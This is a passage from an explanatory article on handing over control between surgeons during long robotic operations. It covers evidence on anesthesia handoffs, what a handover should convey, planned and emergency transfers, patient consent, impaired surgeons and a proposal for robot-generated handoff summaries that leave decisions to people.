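Much of the disagreement probably comes from the kinds of operation in which handoffs occur. The Ontario operations with a handoff lasted 5 hours 20 minutes on average, two hours longer than the others, and were more often urgent. Recorded differences explained about half of the unadjusted 14-percentage-point gap in bad outcomes, and unrecorded ones may explain some of the rest. For example, a serious bleed can cause a handoff by prolonging an operation past the end of a shift. Even after adjustment, surgical wounds broke open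 more often in operations with a handoff (6.4 percent against 3.5 percent), although this probably depends more on the surgery than on the anesthesia.

Random assignment avoids these problems, and HandiCAP's confidence interval excludes even the smallest increase compatible with the Ontario data. But the trial tested handoffs under favorable conditions. It did not include operations at night or on weekends, according to a summary of an investigator's talk on Rethinking Clinical Trials, a website on research methods. In Germany, a supervising anesthesiologist oversees three or four operating rooms and may already know the patient when the anesthesiologist in the room changes. In Ontario, one physician usually cares for the patient directly. The German researchers also told staff what information to pass on, though not how.

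The main result of a recent review of handoffs is doubtful. *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?* (Zou, Chen and Zhang, 2026) combined eight studies and reported a 44 percent higher risk of death or complications with handoffs (a ratio of 1.44). Seven of those studies had adjusted ratios between 0.89 and 1.23, and the eighth, which was the smallest, had 1.44. An average of these figures cannot be 1.44, so the review may have combined unadjusted results. One of the seven, *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications* (O'Reilly-Shah, Melanson and colleagues, 2019), was designed to examine the effect of such adjustments and found no clear link between handoffs and complications in 12,111 operations.

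Heart surgery may be different. *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality Among Adults* found a higher risk of death after anesthesia handoffs among 102,156 heart surgery patients in Ontario, but it also used existing records rather than randomly assigning handoffs.

The HandiCAP trial makes it unlikely that changing anesthesiologists during the day does much harm on average. Changing surgeons could still be riskier. A new anesthesiologist can read hours of blood pressures and drug doses from a chart, but a new surgeon has no chart showing exactly where the previous one had trouble separating two layers of tissue.

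### What the next surgeon must learn

The surgeon in the earlier example was called in overnight before a five-hour robotic bladder removal. After three hours the bladder is out, and a colleague has arrived to rebuild the urinary tract.

| What the colleague must learn | Example | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | An unusual vein crosses the right side of the pelvis | First surgeon, pointing at the live picture |
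| Completed steps | The bladder and lymph nodes are out, and clips close both tubes from the kidneys | First surgeon |
| Blood loss | 400 milliliters, with no transfusion so far | Anesthesiologist |
| Unresolved risks | The wall of the rectum looks thin in one place | First surgeon |
| Instruments and loose items | One arm is holding the bowel aside, with a sponge behind it | Robot display and scrub nurse |
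| Active robot functions | Motion scaling is 3:1 and all automatic help is off | Robot display |
| Plan if trouble occurs | If the pelvis bleeds heavily, the team will open the abdomen | Whole team |

The thin patch on the rectum is the easiest detail to miss in the handover. Only the first surgeon knows about it, and the bowel may soon cover it. If it gives way days later, the patient could develop a dangerous infection that a stitch during the operation would have prevented.

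Operating-room staff often leave out such details. UHN Research's *Beyond the Surgical Safety Checklist* (2023) describes a study in which researchers observed operating rooms for 38 days and conducted 41 short interviews. Handoffs had no standard form and rarely involved the whole team. Staff tended to assume that they could arrange a handoff without consulting others and that team members were interchangeable.

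A short checklist can help staff cover far more of the important information in a handoff. Stephens, Anderson and colleagues, in *Surgical Intraoperative Handoff Initiative*, audited 23 operations at a veterans' hospital in Kentucky and found that scrub staff, who manage the instruments, covered only 34 percent of the important items on average. The team then put up a checklist called SHRIMPS, which includes needles, sponges, hidden items, medicines, specimens and the current point in the procedure. Staff covered 99.6 percent of the items in the next 15 operations and 98.2 percent in a later group of 68. Each handoff took a little over a minute. After audits showed that staff often forgot to tell the surgeon about the handoff, the team added "surgeon aware" to the list.

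These results do not show that patients benefited, because the researchers counted the items staff mentioned, not injuries. Staff may also have been more thorough because someone was auditing them. The evidence on anesthesia checklists has similar weaknesses. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's *The Evidence Base for Optimal Conduct of Handoffs* reports that an electronic checklist helped anesthesiologists pass on and remember critical information, but that most such studies only compared results before and after the change. A surgeon's checklist would also need to cover anatomy and doubtful tissue in more detail than SHRIMPS does.

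### A planned transfer

A transfer in the bladder operation could go as follows.

1. Half an hour before the bladder is out, the surgeon asks for the colleague, who watches the rest of that step on a monitor or at a second console.
2. The surgeon finishes the step and checks for bleeding. No needle is in the tissue and no vessel is half cut. The arm holding the bowel stays still.
3. With the whole team listening, the surgeon goes through the items in the table. The anesthesiologist reports the blood loss, and a nurse counts the needles and sponges. The colleague repeats the unresolved risks aloud and asks questions.
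4. The colleague says, "I am taking over the operation," and the surgeon confirms it. A nurse records the time.
5. The surgeons change places at the console.
6. The colleague checks the settings, moves one instrument slightly in open space, and begins. The first surgeon stays until the colleague has no more questions.

The spoken acceptance matters because logging in to a robot does not make anyone responsible for the patient. On the da Vinci X and Xi, any number of surgeons can log in during a case, but only one can be logged in to a console at a time, according to Intuitive's *Software Update*, so the first surgeon logs out before the colleague logs in. The colleague also has to adjust the seat, viewer and armrest, though surgeons can save their settings, as UCSF's training guide *Intro to Robotic Surgery Simulation* explains. Nobody controls the instruments for that minute or so, which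 is another reason to wait for a stable point.

With two consoles, the colleague taking over can be seated and ready before the transfer. The surgeons should still say aloud who controls each instrument, to prevent mode confusion.

### An emergency transfer

If the surgeon instead collapses at the console while an artery is bleeding, there is no time for the full list. The new surgeon first needs to know where the blood is coming from, what the instruments are holding and what the team has already tried, and can hear the rest once the bleeding stops.

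If a qualified surgeon is at a second console, that surgeon takes control at once and says so. Otherwise, a surgeon at the bedside may be the best replacement. *Robotic distal pancreatectomy using two-surgeon technique (TAKUMI-4)* describes robotic removal of part of the pancreas in which the surgeon beside the patient also understands the robot and helps with suction and clips. Such a surgeon has followed the operation and needs little briefing, but someone else must then take over at the bedside.

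If nobody present can operate the robot, the team may have to open the abdomen. Intuitive Surgical explains in its draft manual for the older da Vinci Si that the emergency stop button leaves the instruments in place. Closed grips stay closed but may hold less firmly, so someone must watch any instrument that is clamping a vessel. The team then removes the instruments and camera, disconnects the tubes they entered through, and moves the robot's arms away.

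The manual recommends opening the grips from the console whenever possible. If nobody is at the console and the robot is still working normally, the team must press the emergency stop before opening the grips by hand. Otherwise, the instrument could move unexpectedly inside the patient.

### Whether the change is worth it

A handoff adds most of its risk at once, while a tired surgeon adds risk for as long as the operation continues. If the new surgeon is equally skilled, handing over reduces the total risk when:

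extra risk per hour from fatigue × hours left > extra risk from the handoff

If fatigue added half a percentage point to the risk of a complication in each remaining hour, and a handoff added one point, handing over with three hours left would avoid 1.5 points of risk and add one. With one hour left, it would avoid only half a point and still add one. Nobody has measured either number for surgeons, but the calculation shows why a handoff makes more sense before a long reconstruction than before closing the skin.

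The colleague's skill can matter more than either number. A rested surgeon who does two bladder removals a year may be a worse choice than a tired one who does two a week. At night, the only qualified colleague might be at home half an hour away and just as short of sleep. A department can avoid some of these problems by booking a second surgeon in advance.

The surgeons can also share the work instead of one handing the whole operation to the other. The colleague might do only the most delicate stitching, or watch and advise. The first surgeon would stay in the room and could answer questions about the case even when too tired to operate well.

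### The patient's consent

A patient under anesthetic cannot agree to a new surgeon, so the first surgeon should raise the possibility of a handover before the operation. The patient needs to know who might take over, which parts they might do, and why. The standard consent form in English NHS hospitals warns patients that the hospital cannot guarantee a particular surgeon. But this general warning is a poor substitute for a conversation if the surgeon has been up all night and a handover is likely.

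Some patients will agree to only one surgeon. The hospital should settle before the anesthetic whether another surgeon may take over. If the chosen surgeon tires, a break or a colleague's advice would respect the patient's choice better than a change of surgeon. In an emergency, a qualified replacement should act to save the patient's life. Afterward, the hospital should tell the patient who did each part of the operation and why.

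### When an impaired surgeon refuses help

A surgeon who is tired but working well should decide whether to hand over. The decision should not be left to a surgeon who is falling asleep at the console, cannot name the next step or keeps repeating the same error. Anyone in the room should be able to describe what they have seen and ask the surgeon to stop at the next safe point. UHN researchers found that hierarchy hindered communication in surgical teams, so a nurse may need an agreed phrase and a promise of protection to speak up.

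If the surgeon refuses to hand over, the anesthesiologist or the nurse in charge should call a senior surgeon whom the hospital has named in advance. The senior surgeon should come to the room, watch the operation and speak to the operating surgeon. Only the senior surgeon, or another medical leader with the same power, should be able to require a handover. In the United States, hospital bylaws commonly let designated leaders immediately suspend a doctor's right to practice at the hospital when a patient is in imminent danger.

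A replacement should be ready before the first surgeon leaves, unless continuing is more dangerous than stopping. While waiting, the team can control bleeding and delay any new step. The team should never remove a surgeon because of a sensor's fatigue score alone, since the sensors are too unreliable. A surgeon's inability to say which vessel they are about to cut is much stronger evidence that they should be replaced.

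### A proposal for the robot

A robot could make handoffs easier by suggesting when to consider one and preparing a factual summary. Nobody appears to have tested this proposal during surgery.

Song, Vemana and colleagues (2013), in *The second "time-out"*, proposed that teams stop three to four hours into a long robotic operation to go through a checklist, which could take as little as a few minutes. With the lights on, they check the patient's position, blood loss and equipment. The surgeon reviews the operation's progress and considers whether to take a break, change the assistant or ask another surgeon for advice. A few surgeons at Washington University in St. Louis tried it voluntarily and liked it. Song and colleagues do not report whether patients did better.

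The robot could suggest this pause at a stable point, and the surgeon could postpone or decline it. If the surgeon decided to hand over, the screen would show the length of the operation so far, the position of each instrument, which grips were closed, the motion scaling and any active automatic functions. It could also replay video of an earlier bleed.

Software could try to list the completed steps from the video, but the surgeon would have to confirm them, because the program in the rabbit experiment usually misidentified the phase of the operation. The robot also has no way to record a worry that the surgeon has not mentioned. A summary that left out the thin patch on the rectum could lead the colleague to think that nothing was wrong, so the screen should leave the unresolved risks blank until the first surgeon states them.

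With two consoles, the robot could keep the colleague's controls inactive until both surgeons had confirmed the change, with a separate emergency override in case a surgeon could not respond. The robot would not transfer control by itself. It also would not choose who takes over, because it lacks information about who is competent, rested and acceptable to the patient.

Researchers could test the robot's summary in a simulator. They would stop an operation halfway, plant several hidden problems such as a weak clip or a forgotten sponge, and randomly assign the surgeons taking over to receive a spoken handoff with or without the summary. They could count how many problems each group missed. In a third group, the tired surgeon would finish the operation, so researchers could compare that with handing over.
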